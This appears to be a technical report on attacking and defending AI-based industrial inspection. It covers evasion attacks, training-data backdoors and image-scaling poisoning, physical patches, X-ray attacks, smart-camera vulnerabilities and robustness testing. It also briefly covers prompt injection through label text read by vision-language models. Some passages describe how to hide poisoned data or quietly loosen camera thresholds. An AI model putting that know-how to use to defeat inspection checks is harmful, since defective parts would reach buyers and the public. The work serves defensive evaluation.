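One result in the table looks wrong. The score for carpet is 0.607 on unaltered pictures and 0.849 under attack, but a working attack should not improve a detector's score. If the two numbers were swapped, correcting them would change each MVTec AD average by less than two points. But the score also rises under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 0.928 to 0.964. In both cases, the attack may have failed to find the model's weaknesses.

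The testing was otherwise thorough. It included PGD aimed at the final anomaly score, with 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points, and several other attacks. The strongest attack lowered the MVTec AD score to 0.748. A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's internals, lowered it only to 0.834.

### Scoring each patch

Nafez and colleagues also train on artificial defects, but their detector, PatchGuard, scores each small patch of the picture and can show where the damage is. To create a defect, the software finds the region that probably contains the object and distorts a tilted rectangle there, with sides between 5% and 30% of the picture's. The rectangle's position determines which patches should get a high score.

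PatchGuard uses a *vision transformer*, a network in which each image patch draws information from other patches. Images that made the network draw on more patches were harder to attack, so training rewards the network for spreading its attention widely. The paper's mathematical argument for this gives only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, so it doesn't prove that wider attention forces the attacker to make a larger change. The experiment is better evidence, because adding the reward raised the score on attacked MVTec AD images from 0.607 to 0.711. The score on clean images fell slightly, from 0.893 to 0.881.

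Those results are for a budget of 8/255, four times that of the other two studies. Undefended detectors fell to between 0 and 0.137. The larger budget makes the test harder, but it also makes it less safe to assume that the correct verdict stays the same. An attacker can darken a bright scratch by eight levels and brighten the metal around it by eight, which erases a scratch with a contrast of 16 levels or less so that no detector could find it.

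The researchers also tested PatchGuard against AutoAttack and attacks designed for models that mark regions of a picture. The strongest of these brought the score to 0.692.

| Defence | Budget | Clean AUROC | Under PGD | Under the strongest attack reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD (Cao and colleagues) | 2/255 | 0.939 | 0.811 | 0.756, on four of fifteen objects |
| COBRA (Mirzaei and colleagues) | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
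| PatchGuard (Nafez and colleagues) | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The table doesn't rank the three defences, because the attack budgets differ. ZARND, an older defence, scored 0.301 under attack with a budget of 2/255 in the COBRA comparison and 0.110 with a budget of 8/255 in the PatchGuard comparison. COBRA and PatchGuard do most of their extra computation during training, so they should delay the inspection line less than AdvRAD's rebuilding step does.

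All three defences greatly improve on detectors whose scores fall almost to zero under attack, but none comes close to what a factory needs. PatchCore was impractical on real production parts with an AUROC of 0.88, and these detectors score only about 0.7 to 0.8 under attack. Each team also tested its own defence, and COBRA and PatchGuard have three researchers in common. Other researchers have broken many published defences for image classifiers, so independent tests would be more useful than further results from the teams that built these defences.

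### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Many newer detectors start from a large model that somebody else has trained, such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to represent images and text in the same way. A detector can use CLIP to compare a picture with descriptions of a normal item and a damaged one, without training on that item. *LiZAD* (2026) introduces a small detector of this kind and argues that earlier ones need too much memory and time for real production lines. If so, few factories are likely to run those earlier detectors yet.

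These detectors compute their scores with ordinary neural networks, so PGD applies to them in principle. The three defence studies focused on detectors that don't compare images with text, so their numbers may not apply to these detectors.

A detector's pretrained part may make it easier to attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a PGD attack on a detector that learns from only a few pictures. The detector uses an unmodified copy of DINOv2, a public vision model, and adds a small module that scores each patch. The attacker in this study knows the whole detector. A real attacker could download DINOv2 and would have to guess only the added module. Factories that build on the same public model may also share its weaknesses.

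Pretrained models might also help with defence. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP to flag altered pictures without training on any attack. With some text prompts, it clearly separated altered pictures from ordinary ones for most attacks. The hardest to detect were DeepFool and CW, which both search for the smallest change that works, as a careful supplier hiding a defect would. The tests used small everyday photographs, so they don't show whether the method can tell an attack from a real scratch, which it would also have to do on an inspection line.

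### Attacking through the training pictures

An attacker who supplies training pictures can tamper with the model long before it inspects a defective part. In a *backdoor attack*, the model learns from these pictures to treat a chosen mark, or *trigger*, as a sign that an item is good. It works normally on pictures without the trigger.

*BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) describes a backdoor for DeepSAD, a detector that trains on many good pictures and some labelled abnormal ones. DeepSAD turns each picture into a point, learns to gather the good ones around a centre, and uses the squared distance from that centre as the anomaly score. The trigger was a small white square in each corner. The researchers put it only on good pictures, which kept their correct labels, so a person who checked the labels would find no mistakes. This is called a *clean-label* attack.

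BadSAD relies on the training pictures, but it also assumes that the attacker runs the training and can change what the model learns to do. The altered training pulls the good pictures with squares towards the other good pictures. It also keeps abnormal pictures outside the boundary but close enough that adding the squares to one can later bring it inside.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), treating one class as good and the rest as abnormal. The table shows how often the detector passed abnormal pictures that contained the trigger.

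| What the attacker does | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2.3% | 26.6% |
| Puts squares on good pictures | 4.3% | 18.5% | 54.6% |
| Puts squares on abnormal pictures and labels them good | 84.8% | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| Puts squares on good pictures and changes the training | 97.1% | 92.9% | 86.7% |

An attacker who supplied correctly labelled pictures had little effect on the digits but roughly doubled the misses on the photographs. Supplying wrongly labelled pictures was far more effective and required no control over the training. Checking the pictures labelled "good" is therefore especially valuable for a factory, because in the wrong-label attack some of them visibly show abnormal items.

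An ordinary acceptance test might not reveal the backdoor, because its pictures don't contain the trigger. On the digits, the full attack lowered the AUROC only from 0.976 to 0.962. On the photographs, it fell from 0.774 to 0.675, which a buyer with a clean model for comparison would notice. Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. On the digits, more than 87% of the pictures with the trigger still passed at every threshold that kept detection good.

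None of these pictures show industrial parts, and telling a 3 from a 7 is different from finding a crack, so the numbers are weak evidence of how well a backdoor would work in a factory.

Attacks on some anomaly detectors may not need a trigger. If a supplier slips pictures of parts with a certain flaw into the good set, PatchCore may store patches that show the flaw, and later parts with the same flaw will closely match those patches.

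### Hiding the evidence from a reviewer

Reviewing the training pictures helps only if the reviewer checks the version the model receives. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used image scaling to hide changes to training pictures. The changes became clear only after the software shrank the pictures.

In one experiment, researchers put a black square in the corner of some CIFAR-10 training pictures and changed those pictures' labels to a class of their choice. When they altered 5% of the training pictures, the network assigned that class to almost every test picture with the square. Hiding the square so that it appeared only after the pictures were scaled down didn't lower the success rate. The full-size pictures had some unusual noise in the corner, which a hurried reviewer could easily overlook.

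The other experiment left the labels correct. To make the network classify one particular dog as a cat, the researchers blended a faint copy of the dog, at 30% strength, into many cat pictures. A person could see traces of the dog in the blended pictures, but scaling hid them, so the full-size files looked like ordinary cats. An equivalent attack on an inspection system would blend a picture of a cracked blade into pictures of good ones. The attacker would need to know in advance which picture the system will judge, so this attack suits a supplier who submits image files better than one whose parts the customer photographs.

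A detector that compared brightness before and after resizing caught 94.5% of the blended pictures with 1% false alarms, but it failed on the small black squares. When the researchers adjusted the blended pictures to keep the brightness distribution similar, detection became much less reliable. A factory would do better to review and store training pictures at the size the model receives, because both the square and the dog are visible at that size.

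### Could the attacker simply change the verdict?

A common objection to this research is that anyone who can alter the pixels could alter the verdict instead. Changing "reject" to "pass" in a database or raising the threshold doesn't require computing gradients.

The objection is convincing for most attacks on a live station. To run PGD there, an attacker needs a copy of the model and a way to change each frame between the camera and the model. Someone with that much access to the station's computer can probably change the decision rule too. The attacker would also need to calculate new changes for each part, because changes made for one photograph may not work on the next.

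Some employees may be able to write to the image store but not to the verdicts, especially if a separate system stores the verdicts. An auditor who reruns the model on the stored images would also discover an edited verdict, because the model would reject the part again. If the attacker altered the stored image instead, the model would pass the part again. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the image that the attacker could not reach, or a different kind of model.

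A supplier who delivers inspection images with the goods controls the pixels but has no access to the customer's verdict, so the objection doesn't apply. But the supplier could more easily send a picture of a good part, as in the boiler weld case. Altering pixels is worth the trouble only if the customer would notice the substitution, perhaps by matching surface marks in the picture to the part. The alteration also gives the supplier an excuse if the part later breaks. The picture still shows the crack, so the pass looks like an ordinary mistake by the AI, whereas a substituted picture would be evidence of fraud.

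This supplier would have a harder time than the attackers in the PGD experiments. Without the customer's model, the supplier would need a black-box attack or a similar public model. The supplier's changes would also have to survive the customer's resizing and any compression, whereas Cao and colleagues worked with pictures already reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The near-zero scores for undefended detectors are therefore the worst case, and a supplier would probably succeed less often.

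The objection that an attacker could simply edit the verdict fails most clearly for training pictures. Quiring and Rieck describe an insider who can change the training data but not the model or the training process. This insider has no verdict to edit, because the part that will exploit the backdoor may not have been made yet. Neither does an outside company that trains the model and hands it over. A factory that locks down its verdict database but accepts training pictures from anyone is protected against someone who edits verdicts, but not against someone who tampers with the training data.

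## Can an attack come through the scene, the camera or its network?

An attacker who can't alter the image files may still be able to change what the camera photographs, disturb the camera while it works, or break into it over the factory's network. The best evidence on objects placed in view comes from baggage X-rays and street scenes, and the best evidence on network break-ins is from a widely used factory camera.

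### What a physical attack has to survive

The most studied physical attack is the *adversarial patch*, a pattern that someone computes to mislead a model, then prints and puts in view. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, surveyed more than 100 studies of physical attacks and wrote the picture that reaches the model as

x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c).

- x is the ordinary picture, and δ is the pattern as the attacker computed it.
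- M is manufacture, which changes the pattern according to the printer and the paper.
- c is the set of conditions when the camera takes the picture, such as light, angle, distance and blur.
- R is the second capture, in which the camera turns the printed pattern back into pixels.

An attacker who edits an image file can change its pixels by exactly δ. If the attacker has to print the image, a printer whose ink varies by five levels across a page would probably obscure the two-level pixel changes described earlier. Attackers who work through the physical scene therefore mostly use visible patterns and try to make them look ordinary.

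Printed colours differ from the ones on the screen, and the surroundings add noise to the recorded pixels even under controlled conditions, according to *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025). In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), the photographed patch had paler colours than the original, and its effect depended heavily on its position in the scene. Simulations didn't reproduce this well. Original patches and imitations of printed ones performed about equally in the same simulated position, but differently in front of a real camera.

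Distance blurs a patch's pattern. Suppose the patch is a black and white checkerboard whose squares are each one camera pixel wide at 2 metres. At 4 metres, each pixel covers four squares, two of each colour, so the whole patch becomes a uniform grey.

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) designed patches to hide people from a detector, with a coarser structure to resist this blurring. They measured *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Pasting their best patch into photographs lowered the score of the detector it was designed for from 100 to 16. A patch of random dots lowered the score only to 92.

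For the physical tests, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the viewing angle by up to 45 degrees to either side. The effect tended to weaken with distance, but with large jumps that they attributed to other factors, such as losses in the camera and the room's light. Paper prints would probably have done worse, because a screen avoids printing errors.

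The results against unfamiliar detectors matter most for a supplier who doesn't have the customer's model. When the same patch was pasted into pictures, seven other detectors scored between 34 and 78. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests against other detectors but judged the results not good enough to report.

Poor image quality doesn't always protect the model from a patch, however. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted ten known patches into photographs and then added the kinds of noise that cameras produce. ResNet-50, the classifier from the resizing tests, was right 83% of the time on clean pictures, 61% with a patch, and 12% to 20% with a patch and noise. The patches' success rate against it rose from 7% to about 30% when noise was added. They succeeded less than 6% of the time against a vision transformer, even with noise. The comparison doesn't include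 noise without a patch, so noise alone may explain part of the lost accuracy.

### Why a factory is both easier and harder to attack

Most of the conditions that weakened these patches stay constant in a factory. The camera stays at one distance and angle, the lamps don't change, and the conveyor delivers each part to nearly the same place, so c in the formula has almost a single value. An attacker therefore needs a pattern that works in one set of conditions, rather than the thousands in which a patch on a pedestrian has to work. An insider might also be able to test patterns in front of the real camera, which an outside supplier usually can't do, and so avoid guesswork about colours.

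An attacker still has to contend with printer errors and, on shiny parts such as Ashraf's steel sleeves, with highlights that move from one photograph to the next. A small part may also have little room for a pattern.

The constant scene helps the defender too, because a sticker on a turbine blade is out of place in a way that a poster on a street isn't. An anomaly detector trained on clean blades would probably give the sticker a high score, so the attacker would need a pattern that hides both the sticker and the defect. A supervised detector is more vulnerable because it may not flag the sticker.

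Cruder methods may also work better. A saboteur can smear grease on good parts to cause false rejects. A supplier can cause an escape by filling a crack and painting over it, so the photograph correctly shows an undamaged surface. No improvement to the model would catch that crack, but an inspection below the surface might.

Published evidence about patches in factories is thinner than trade articles suggest. In *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, Amos (2025) tells manufacturers that a system called MAGIC creates patches that fool detectors "in real factory scenes". He adds that the environment can reduce patches' success by up to 64%, but doesn't name the study that produced this figure.

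In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) used three cooperating AI agents to design a patch, choose where to place it in a driving scene and check the result. They report that it worked against three object detectors, in edited pictures and in photographs of real scenes.

Their preliminary experiments are more useful for inspection. They took patches from an earlier attack, which were meant to make a detector report a nonexistent stop sign, and pasted them into street scenes and onto a blank background. The patches generally worked less well in the street scenes than on the blank background. One patch made the detector report a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 out of 1 in one street scene and nothing in another. Large patches worked about equally well anywhere in the picture, while the effect of small ones depended on their position. Reporting a nonexistent stop sign corresponds to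 a false reject, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a patch could hide a defect.

### The X-ray attack

Printed patterns are useless against an X-ray scanner, which records how much of the beam gets through an object. The intensity that remains after a thickness x is

I = I₀ · e^(−μx),

where I₀ is the original intensity and μ depends on the material. Suppose a layer of ink is a thousandth of a centimetre thick and has a μ of 0.2 per centimetre. It absorbs 0.02% of the beam, while one step on an 8-bit grey scale is about 0.4%. The ink is invisible to the scanner whatever its colour.

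X-ray images also show things on top of one another. If a shoe lets through half the beam and a book below it lets through half of what remains, the place where they overlap has a quarter of the original intensity. An object in a bag therefore changes the picture of everything above and below it, and other luggage can spoil the picture of the attacker's object in the same way.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, developed an attack for these conditions, which they believed to be the first physical attack on X-ray detection of prohibited items. They computed the shape and position of small objects to be placed in the bag near the prohibited item without covering it. To do this, they calculated gradients, as in PGD, through a simplified mathematical model of the scanner. The objects took up about 2% of the image.

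The researchers first tested the attack by editing X-ray images and running them through two general detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two built for X-ray screening, DOAM and LIM. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, which is its average precision for each of five kinds of blade, averaged across the five. The middle column is a control in which the added objects had no special design.

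| Detector | No added objects | Ordinary objects | Attack objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

In the control, clutter alone lowered scores by 6 to 12 points, and the attack's design accounts for the rest of the drop. On a second data set, which includes batteries, liquids and electronic devices, the attack lowered scores by about 30 points instead of 50. It barely affected the detection of laptops, probably because a small object leaves most of a laptop visible. When the researchers designed objects for one detector and tested them on another, the blade scores were between 27 and 55, so an attacker without the right model loses some of the effect, but not all of it.

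These numbers don't measure how many items the detector missed, because the main version of the attack counts any wrong label as a success. A checkpoint would still stop a folding knife that the software labelled as a utility knife. Liu and colleagues also tested a version designed to make the detector label items as background. Under this version, DOAM's score fell only to 38.8, but it missed 1,632 items, compared with 1,274 under the main version. The test set had 1,776 images, so if each showed about one blade, the detector missed roughly nine in ten. For this count, the detector reported only items it was at least 80% confident about, so a checkpoint with a lower threshold would miss fewer.

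### From edited images to a real scanner

The researchers then made 16 of the objects, which they had designed using a copy of DOAM. They packed the objects with ordinary belongings and prohibited blades, and scanned them with a commercial machine of a type common in stations and airports, which produced 80 attack images. They tested three detectors.

| Position of the objects | DOAM | LIM | Faster R-CNN |
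|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.4 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Position that the attack calculated | 33.2 | 29.5 | 24.7 |
| Slightly shifted and turned | 51.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Anywhere in the bag | 76.2 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

With exact placement, the real objects worked about as well as the edited images. A small shift reduced the attack's effect by roughly 20 to 30 points. Bags get jostled on the way to the scanner, so the row for slightly shifted objects is probably closer to what a passenger could achieve. With random placement, detector performance fell by 15 to 20 points, but ordinary clutter may account for much of that. Eighty images across four kinds of blade are also too few for precise averages.

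For a larger set of scans, the researchers packed 210 arrangements and added objects one at a time. DOAM's score fell from 91.7 to 73.0 with one added object and to 27.5 with four.

The researchers used a commercial X-ray scanner but ran its images through their own detectors, because the manufacturer's detection software was a business secret and they couldn't use it. The experiment shows that the attack still works when a real scanner produces the images. It is unknown whether the attack would fool the software that an airport buys, though its transfer between detectors makes this plausible. The paper's introduction therefore claims too much when it describes a successful attack on a commercial X-ray inspection system. The researchers informed two suppliers of inspection services and an airport user of the results.

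A limited search found no later physical attack on X-ray detectors. The 2023 results assume a single view from above, whereas the CT scanners at Frankfurt combine many views into a three-dimensional image. An object that interferes with a knife in one view may be clearly separate from it in another, so the attack should be harder against CT, but the experiment doesn't test this. In an industrial radiograph, an extra object beside a weld would stand out more than it would in a bag full of strange objects.

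### Three countermeasures and the human screener

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. The simplest, adding random coloured patches to half the training images, raised DOAM's score under attack from 23.1 to 46.7 and barely lowered its score on clean images. With real scans, the score under attack rose from 33.2 to 51.2.

Adversarial training with X-Adv's own objects worked better. An SSD detector trained this way scored 73.5 on clean images and 53.5 under attack, compared with 19.2 under attack for the undefended detector. Training on PGD images gave little protection, because faint changes to every pixel don't resemble a solid object. In the tests with real scans, adversarial training gave an average score of 59.2, but only 17.5 for utility knives. A passenger who knew this could choose to carry a utility knife, so a buyer should ask for results by category.

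The remaining defence was a separate classifier that looks for signs of an attack, and it may be better than the paper suggests. The researchers trained it on images from a different attack and concluded that it failed to generalise, because only 57% to 77% of its answers were correct. But their table also gives it an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.989, so it nearly always gave attack images higher scores than clean ones. Its accuracy was low because the threshold was in the wrong place. An operator could set a new threshold from clean images alone, by choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed.

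The researchers point out that smuggling a prohibited item through would still be difficult because human inspectors also check luggage, and they advised the airport to keep employing them. A knife that the software misses is still visible in the X-ray image, but this safeguard is lost if inspectors review only the images that the software flags. Measuring how reliably people catch such items requires testing the screeners themselves.

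### Disturbing the sensor

Light can change the camera's image without anyone touching the part. A bright beam can push pixels to their maximum value, hiding any scratch inside the white area. A projector can add a pattern that disappears when the projector is turned off.

Flickering light causes stripes in images from cameras that read one row at a time. Suppose the camera reads a row every 10 microseconds and a lamp flickers 1,000 times a second. Each flicker cycle spans 100 rows, so a short exposure produces a bright band of about 50 rows followed by a dark one. A failing lamp can cause the same stripes without an attack. Cameras that capture all the rows at once don't produce stripes, although a whole frame can still come out too dark.

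Something on the lens affects every picture the camera takes. Kumar and Agarwal mention earlier work on a translucent patch for camera lenses, and ordinary dust or oil could also hide small defects. For thermal cameras, Liu and colleagues cite researchers who attacked pedestrian detectors with small light bulbs and special clothing. In the composite panel inspection that EASA describes, stray heat might in principle imitate or obscure the warm area that damage produces.

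A camera sensor measures light as a small voltage and then converts it to a number. Electromagnetic interference from a strong radio signal nearby can add to that voltage. A checksum will usually reveal interference that corrupts the numbers later, on the cable, but not interference that acts before the conversion, because the camera calculates the checksum from the altered numbers.

An operator can look for both problems with a *dark frame*, a picture taken with the station's lamps off. It should be almost black. A bright area suggests stray light, and a regular pattern suggests electrical interference. The check has to run often because it can't detect interference that starts after the picture is taken. Shielded cables and a closed housing around the part prevent much of the trouble.

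### Text on the part

Some newer inspection tools may use a *vision-language model*, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. The model reads text in both the picture and the question, and it cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions that appear in the picture. A crate label saying the contents have already passed inspection could influence the verdict.

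Text on a printed label is visible without resizing, unlike the text in the Trail of Bits tests of Google products. Those products were general assistants, so the tests don't show how often an inspection model would follow instructions on a label. Detectors built on CLIP might have a related weakness, because the captions CLIP learned from often match words visible in the picture.

The safest arrangement is for ordinary software to decide the verdict. The model outputs the position and length of each crack, and the software compares the length with the limit. Misleading text on a label could still cause the model to report no cracks, so testers should photograph the same defective part with and without such text. The system fails the test if adding the text changes the verdict from reject to pass. Software can also cover text before the model runs, provided that it saves the serial number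 first and never covers a place where a defect could be.

### Breaking into the camera

A *smart camera* takes the picture, inspects it and sends the result to the line's controller, all in one housing, so anyone who controls the camera controls the result. Nozomi Networks, a company that sells security for industrial equipment, found nine vulnerabilities in one such camera, the Cognex In-Sight IS2000M-120, and in In-Sight Explorer, the software that manages it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the details on 18 September 2025 in its advisory *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware*. The vulnerabilities affect In-Sight 2000, 7000, 8000 and 9000 series cameras with firmware from version 5 up to 6.5.1, and the same versions of In-Sight Explorer.

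Nozomi describes three ways in:

- Someone on the same part of the network can record an operator's login and send it again. The software encrypts the password, but always with the same key, and that key appears to be built into a program that anybody can download.
- A user with a restricted account can gain full control, because the camera doesn't properly enforce the restrictions.
- A user of the Windows computer that manages the camera can alter its backup files without having any access to the camera. The backups contain the camera's inspection jobs, so the camera runs the altered job after an administrator restores it.

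The backup route is the easiest to overlook because the administrator who restores the file is authorised and does nothing wrong, and the change may have been on the disk for months.

Nozomi warns of downtime and process errors but doesn't report changing an inspection verdict. It is reasonable to infer, though, that someone who can edit the job could probably change verdicts by raising the threshold, shrinking the area the camera checks or making it report "pass" for everything. To avoid notice, an attacker could loosen one limit slightly, so that the reject rate stayed near its usual value.

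CISA had received no reports of attacks using these vulnerabilities when it published the advisory. According to SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking*, the cameras usually sit on closed networks, so an attacker can't reach them directly from the internet. An attacker would first have to get into the factory's network.

As of September 2025, Cognex planned no patches. It described the products as legacy systems not intended for new applications and advised customers to move to the In-Sight 2800, 3800 or 8900 series. But the camera Nozomi tested was still on sale, and SecurityWeek reports that the affected models remain widely used. Replacing a camera on a production line means setting up and testing the inspection again, so many owners will probably keep the old ones for years. Owners should check which software a camera uses rather than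 rely on its model number, because the advisory lists the 8000 series as affected and recommends the 8900 series as a replacement.

### Protecting the camera and its link

CISA recommends putting control equipment behind firewalls, separating it from the office network and keeping it off the internet. If staff need remote access, it recommends an encrypted connection (a VPN), which is only as secure as the devices at either end. Separating the networks in this way, called *segmentation*, stops an attacker who has taken over an office computer from reaching the camera directly. It doesn't protect against someone who plugs a laptop into the camera's own network, or against an altered backup on a computer that belongs on that network.

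*Signed frames* protect pictures on their way from the camera to the inspection computer. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the pixels, its own identity, the frame number and the time, and sends the code with the picture. The computer checks the code and holds the inspected part if the code doesn't match. Someone who changes a pixel could recalculate an ordinary checksum, but can't produce the right code without the key. Because the code covers the frame number and the time, the computer can also refuse an old frame that someone sends again.

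Each camera needs its own key, and the key has to stay out of the software that customers download, or the system will have the same flaw as the Cognex password. The computer also has to check the code before it resizes or compresses the picture, because both change the pixels. A smart camera needs to sign its verdict together with the number of the part.

A signature shows only that the picture came from the camera unchanged. To check the scene, engineers can keep a *reference target* beside the part. This is a more elaborate version of the colour patch in the borescope example, such as a small plate with grey and coloured patches and fine lines. The software measures the target in every frame. Wrong colours can also reveal a change in lighting, and blurred lines suggest a dirty lens.

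A fixed plate can't reveal a repeated frame, because the old frame shows the same plate, but adding a few small lights can. Just before each picture, the controller switches on a random combination of lights, and the software checks that the picture shows that combination. With four lights there are 16 combinations, so an old frame has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. With ten lights, the chance is 1 in 1,024.

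| Attack | Segmented network | Signed frames | Target with random lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern on the part | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Projector or stray light | No effect | No effect | Detects light that reaches the target |
| Interference before the sensor's signal becomes numbers | No effect | No effect | Detects it if the target's pixels change |
| Pixels altered on the network | Makes access harder | Detects it | Detects it only if the target's pixels change |
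| Old frame sent again | Makes access harder | Detects it | Usually detects it |
| Altered inspection job in a smart camera | Makes access harder | No effect | No effect if the camera checks its own target |

Nothing in the table catches a pattern printed on the part. Amos suggests comparing the camera's result with other measurements, such as torque, pressure or a barcode, and sending disagreements to a person. He calls fooling two or three sources at once "exponentially harder", but that holds only if the sources fail independently and respond to the same fault. A barcode can show that the wrong part is in front of the camera, but neither it nor a torque reading will reveal a surface crack. The station needs another way of finding cracks, such as ultrasound or a second camera with different lighting.

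## How is an inspection model tested against hostile and degraded images?

Dim lighting and a dishonest supplier can both cause escapes (defective parts that pass inspection), but they require different tests. An *average-case test* measures how often the model is wrong across a sample of the conditions likely at a station. A *worst-case test* searches for an image that makes the model fail, within set limits on what may change.

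### Why a good average doesn't predict an attack

The simple linear detector described earlier gets opposite results in the two tests. For a defective part to pass inspection, its score has to drop from 0.70 to below 0.50, which is about 100 times the usual effect of random two-level changes to each pixel. A tester could try a billion random versions without seeing one pass, but an attacker who chooses the direction of each change can make the part pass with the same two levels per pixel.

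The average-case result is right for camera noise, which wouldn't cause an escape here. But an attacker chooses pictures deliberately and needs only one that passes, however rare such pictures are.

A bad worst-case result is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in ordinary production. A detector whose AUROC drops to nearly zero under attack may work well for years on a line where nobody alters the images. A tester can't combine the worst-case and ordinary results into one number, because nobody knows how often an attack will happen.

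### A worst-case test in order

Suppose a supplier delivers castings with X-ray image files, and the customer's model checks the files for cracks. The tester first defines the threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Here the supplier can change any pixel but can't see the model, and wants cracked castings to pass rather than good ones to be rejected. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defences, also puts the threat model before any attack. A claim that a model is "robust" can't be checked without a threat model, because nobody has said what the model should withstand.

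The tester next sets the attack budget, which limits how much the attacker may change. For image files, the tester might allow changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels per pixel and count the escapes at each. For a sticker, the budget is its size and the places where it may go. The tester should write these limits down before the first attack, or they may be tempted to report only the budget at which the model did well.

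The tester then runs both white-box attacks, such as PGD, and black-box attacks. One black-box method computes the changes on a similar model, since they may also work on the model being tested. Another submits many slightly different pictures and keeps the changes that lower the score. White-box attacks usually give the higher estimate of the damage, but black-box attacks are closer to what this supplier could do, especially if the tester limits the number of tries to the number of deliveries.

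*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) ran most of these tests on its own defence. The researchers varied the attack's budget and number of steps, transferred attacks from another model, and added a random search that needed no gradients. They also checked that the gradient attack had *converged*, meaning that further steps no longer improved it, because stopping an attack early makes any model look stronger.

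After these standard attacks, the tester needs one designed for the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. If a station blurs each picture slightly to remove an attacker's changes, the tester includes the blur in the attack's calculations and searches for changes that survive it. If the developers then modify the defence, the old result no longer applies and the tester has to adapt the attack again.

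*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers tests with an attacker who does not know about the defence to be of very little use. Two researchers who used such a test in 2017, to show that some defences failed even against an uninformed attacker, later regretted not making that purpose clear. For a factory, the test is still worth reporting briefly, because an outside supplier may not know that the station blurs its pictures. But secrecy is weak protection, as Trail of Bits found with resizing methods.

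The tester should also repeat each attack from several random starting points, because PGD can get stuck at a picture where no small step strengthens the attack. If each attempt on a picture has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Reporting only the most successful attack can undercount the defective parts a supplier could get past the model. Suppose two attacks each get 30 of 100 defective castings past the model, and 10 of those castings get past with either attack. The tester would report 30 escapes, but a supplier who chooses the attack separately for each casting would get 50 through. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting the most damaging attack on each image.

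Physical trials come last because they are slow and need a pattern that already works in software. The tester can skip them here because this supplier submits files, but a threat model that includes stickers or objects in a bag requires them. The trials need controls. When Bagley and colleagues tested patches on cardboard figures, they also showed a black screen and a screen of random noise in the same position. The detector's confidence in the figures fell with distance even without a computed patch, so without controls, the testers would have attributed some of that drop to the patch. For a defective part, a tester would photograph it bare, then with a random sticker, then with the computed sticker of the same size.

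### When a defence only hides the gradient

PGD fails if the gradient gives it no useful direction, even when the model is as easy to fool as before. Suppose the developers of the linear detector round its score to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the rounded score, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the picture unchanged. The defective part keeps its score of 0.70, and the test report shows no successful attacks. But the earlier changes of two levels still lower the unrounded score to 0.31, which the software rounds to 0.30, and the part passes.

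Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and it can happen by accident. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) lists three causes: removing the gradients, making them very small or adding noise. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) gives the example of binarised networks, in which each internal value is one of only two numbers. These networks mask gradients more than ordinary networks do, so they can look more robust than they are. This could mislead the buyer of a smart camera, because developers often simplify a network's numbers to fit it on a small processor.

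Several checks can reveal the problem:

- An attack with many small steps should do better than one with a single large step, but not enormously better. If it does worse, it is probably stuck. If it does far better, the gradient at the original picture was a poor guide.
- White-box attacks should do better than black-box ones. Someone who knows more about the model shouldn't have less success.
- Escapes should rise with the budget until every part passes. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can turn any picture into a picture of a good part.
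- A random search shouldn't find failures that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack shouldn't improve the detector's results, as it seemed to do for COBRA on carpets.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) included the gap between single-step attacks and stronger ones in its checklist. It flagged two models trained on single-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 and a third whose gradients the researchers had deliberately clipped. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, showed the same signs.

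Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that its defence passed the comparisons of steps and of access, and that accuracy fell to zero at large budgets. It concludes that the model is truly robust. However, the checks rule out only the common ways an attack can fail, so a better attack might still succeed.

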